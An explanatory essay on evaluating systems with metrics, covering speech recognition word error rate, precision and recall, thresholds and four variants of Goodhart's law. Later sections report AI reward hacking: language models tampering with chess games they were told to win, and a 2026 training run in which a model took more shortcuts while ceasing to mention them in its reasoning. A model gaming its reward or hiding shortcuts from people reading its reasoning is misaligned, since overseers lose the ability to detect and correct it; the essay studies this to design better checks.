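Users also have needs that WER doesn't measure, such as a short delay. Aksënova and colleagues compare a recogniser that has a WER of 1.5% and a delay of 2.5 seconds with one that has a WER of 1.6% and half the delay. They say the faster one could be the better choice in many settings.

A second metric can also measure just one kind of error. Suppose a voicemail service is choosing between a recogniser with a WER of 3% that gets every phone number wrong and one with a WER of 3.5% that gets almost all of them right. Aksënova and colleagues think the service would almost certainly prefer the second. A separate error rate for phone numbers would show this difference.

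McCowan, Moore and colleagues (2005), in *On the Use of Information Retrieval Measures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, propose replacing WER with two numbers. Recall is the share of the reference words that the recogniser finds, and precision is the share of its output words that are right. Suppose one transcript contains only half of the spoken words, all correct, and another contains every spoken word plus an equal number of invented ones. The first has a WER of 50%, a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. The second has a WER of 100%, a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. A doctor would reject both transcripts, but someone searching a large archive of recordings may prefer the second, despite its higher WER, because a missing word can hide a recording from the search.

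Once there are two numbers, someone has to decide how to combine them. The hospital's total cost is a weighted sum of them. KataGo's utility caps the value of points so they can never outweigh a win. Setting a limit is simpler. The hospital could reject any recogniser with more than five critical errors per 10,000 words and buy the one with the lowest WER among the rest. Recogniser A would fail and B would pass. The hospital wouldn't need to know the cost of a critical error, but it would have to justify the limit of five, and it would reject a recogniser with six critical errors per 10,000 words even if that recogniser made hardly any minor ones.

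Limits can also protect users whose poor results don't show up in an average. Aksënova and colleagues recommend reporting percentiles of WER. A 95th percentile of 20%, for example, means that 95% of recordings have a WER of 20% or less.

### Goodhart's law

A metric that passes these tests can stop working once people try to improve it. Suppose the supplier trains A further to reduce WER, and the new version makes 400 errors, 15 of them critical. WER has fallen from 5% to 4%, but the weighted error total, which counts each critical error as 50 ordinary ones, has risen from 1,088 to 385 + 15 × 50 = 1,135.

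This is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The best-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

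*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them.

In **regressional Goodhart**, the metric reflects the goal plus some unrelated variation, so the system with the highest score has usually benefited from that variation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. An image classifier's lead in accuracy may come partly from luck or from skill specific to predicting ImageNet's labels. If true quality and the unrelated variation are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a two-point lead in the metric reflects, on average, a one-point lead in true quality. The leader is still the best choice, but the buyer should expect its real advantage to be smaller than its lead in score.

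In an extremal divergence, the metric tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. In an even game of Go, a move that raises the win probability usually also gains points. When the win probability is already close to 100%, a program can waste points without noticeably lowering it.

In a **causal** failure, the metric and the goal are correlated, but improving the metric doesn't advance the goal. Recognisers with a low WER are usually useful because they identify words correctly. A developer can also lower WER by making a recogniser write numbers the way the reference transcript does, which doesn't help it identify more words. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem with written answers. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a program that learns to score answers may reward length, and a model trained on its scores may write longer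 answers that are no better.

A failure is **adversarial** when someone with a different aim exploits the metric. The program that captured KataGo's rings won by steering the game into positions where KataGo misjudged its chances. A supplier who tunes a recogniser to the recordings on a public leaderboard exploits buyers in a similar way. A model can also game its own reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considered its models too weak to do this deliberately, but by 2025 some language models were tampering with chess games they had been told to win.

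These problems call for different checks. Testing on new data exposes a model that ranks first by luck, and testing in lopsided games exposes a Go program that wastes points. Scoring a speech recogniser under several spelling rules shows whether it has only learned the spelling conventions of the reference transcripts. If an opponent or supplier is trying to exploit the metric, evaluators need tests that the other side hasn't seen.

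The damage also depends on how far the metric and the goal can differ. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing the metric further does nothing for the goal, and strong when it does harm. They prove that which one occurs depends on how common very large gaps are between metric and goal. If all the gaps are small, an extremely high score has to come mostly from real quality, but if a few outputs have enormous gaps, a search for the highest score is likely to find them. Evaluators should therefore examine the worst disagreements between the metric and human judges, as well as the average disagreement.

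### When a model stopped mentioning its shortcuts

In a 2026 case, a measure improved while the behaviour got worse. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, such as a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. That October, Google reported on a training run that had put direct pressure on what the model wrote there.

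Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, even though the frequency of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the word frequency alone would have wrongly thought that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts.

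If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. On this reading, most of the 61% fall came from the model using fewer telltale words, and very little from changes in what it did.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall, but one small run isn't enough to estimate how large the effect would be elsewhere.

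The case is closest to causal Goodhart. Mentions had been a useful sign of shortcuts because the model tended to write about what it was doing. Pressure on its reasoning weakened that link. Google could detect the problem because it also examined the solutions. A hospital can do something similar by withholding its count of critical errors, and the recordings used to produce it, from the supplier that trains the recogniser.

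### The case for simple shared metrics

All this checking takes time, and there is a good case for one simple number that everyone uses. Even McCowan and colleagues, who want to replace WER, accept that it has helped speech research advance. They say a metric should be automatic and objective, because expensive user trials for each application would make systems harder to compare and would split researchers into separate groups.

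The time that richer metrics take is a serious objection to them. A doctor who spends 20 seconds judging each of the 1,200 errors in the hospital's test needs almost seven hours. That is reasonable for one large purchase but not for a leaderboard of 86 systems, and certainly not for a training run that scores thousands of transcripts.

Richer metrics can also be harder to interpret. Von Neumann and colleagues note that scores based on meaning are comparable only if everyone calculates them with the same language model, which isn't always possible. WER can be hard to interpret too. McCowan and colleagues dislike that it can exceed 100%, but von Neumann and colleagues reply that a metric with a ceiling can register only a limited number of errors.

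A more sophisticated metric is not necessarily harder to exploit. Generative perplexity uses a language model to measure how predictable computer-written text is. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, a generator called Periodic-400 had the second-best score on one collection of text but came last when another language model compared the generators' writing blind.

A metric with adjustable error weights also gives the person choosing it more room to cheat than a shared metric with fixed rules. A hospital manager who already prefers A can make it win by setting the weight of a critical error at 10, and someone who prefers B can set it at 50. The hospital can prevent this by agreeing on the weights before anyone sees the results.

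These arguments are strongest when many teams need to compare their work and the differences between systems are large. For example, WER did well in the test by Gu and colleagues, and ImageNet's ranking of classifiers stayed mostly the same on new pictures. The arguments are weaker for a single buyer who faces rare but serious mistakes, especially when the products differ in design.

A buyer can combine the two approaches by using the shared metric to draw up a shortlist and checking only the shortlisted systems by hand. The cutoff for the shortlist has to be loose, though. If the hospital had excluded every recogniser with a WER above 6%, it would have rejected B before anyone counted critical errors.
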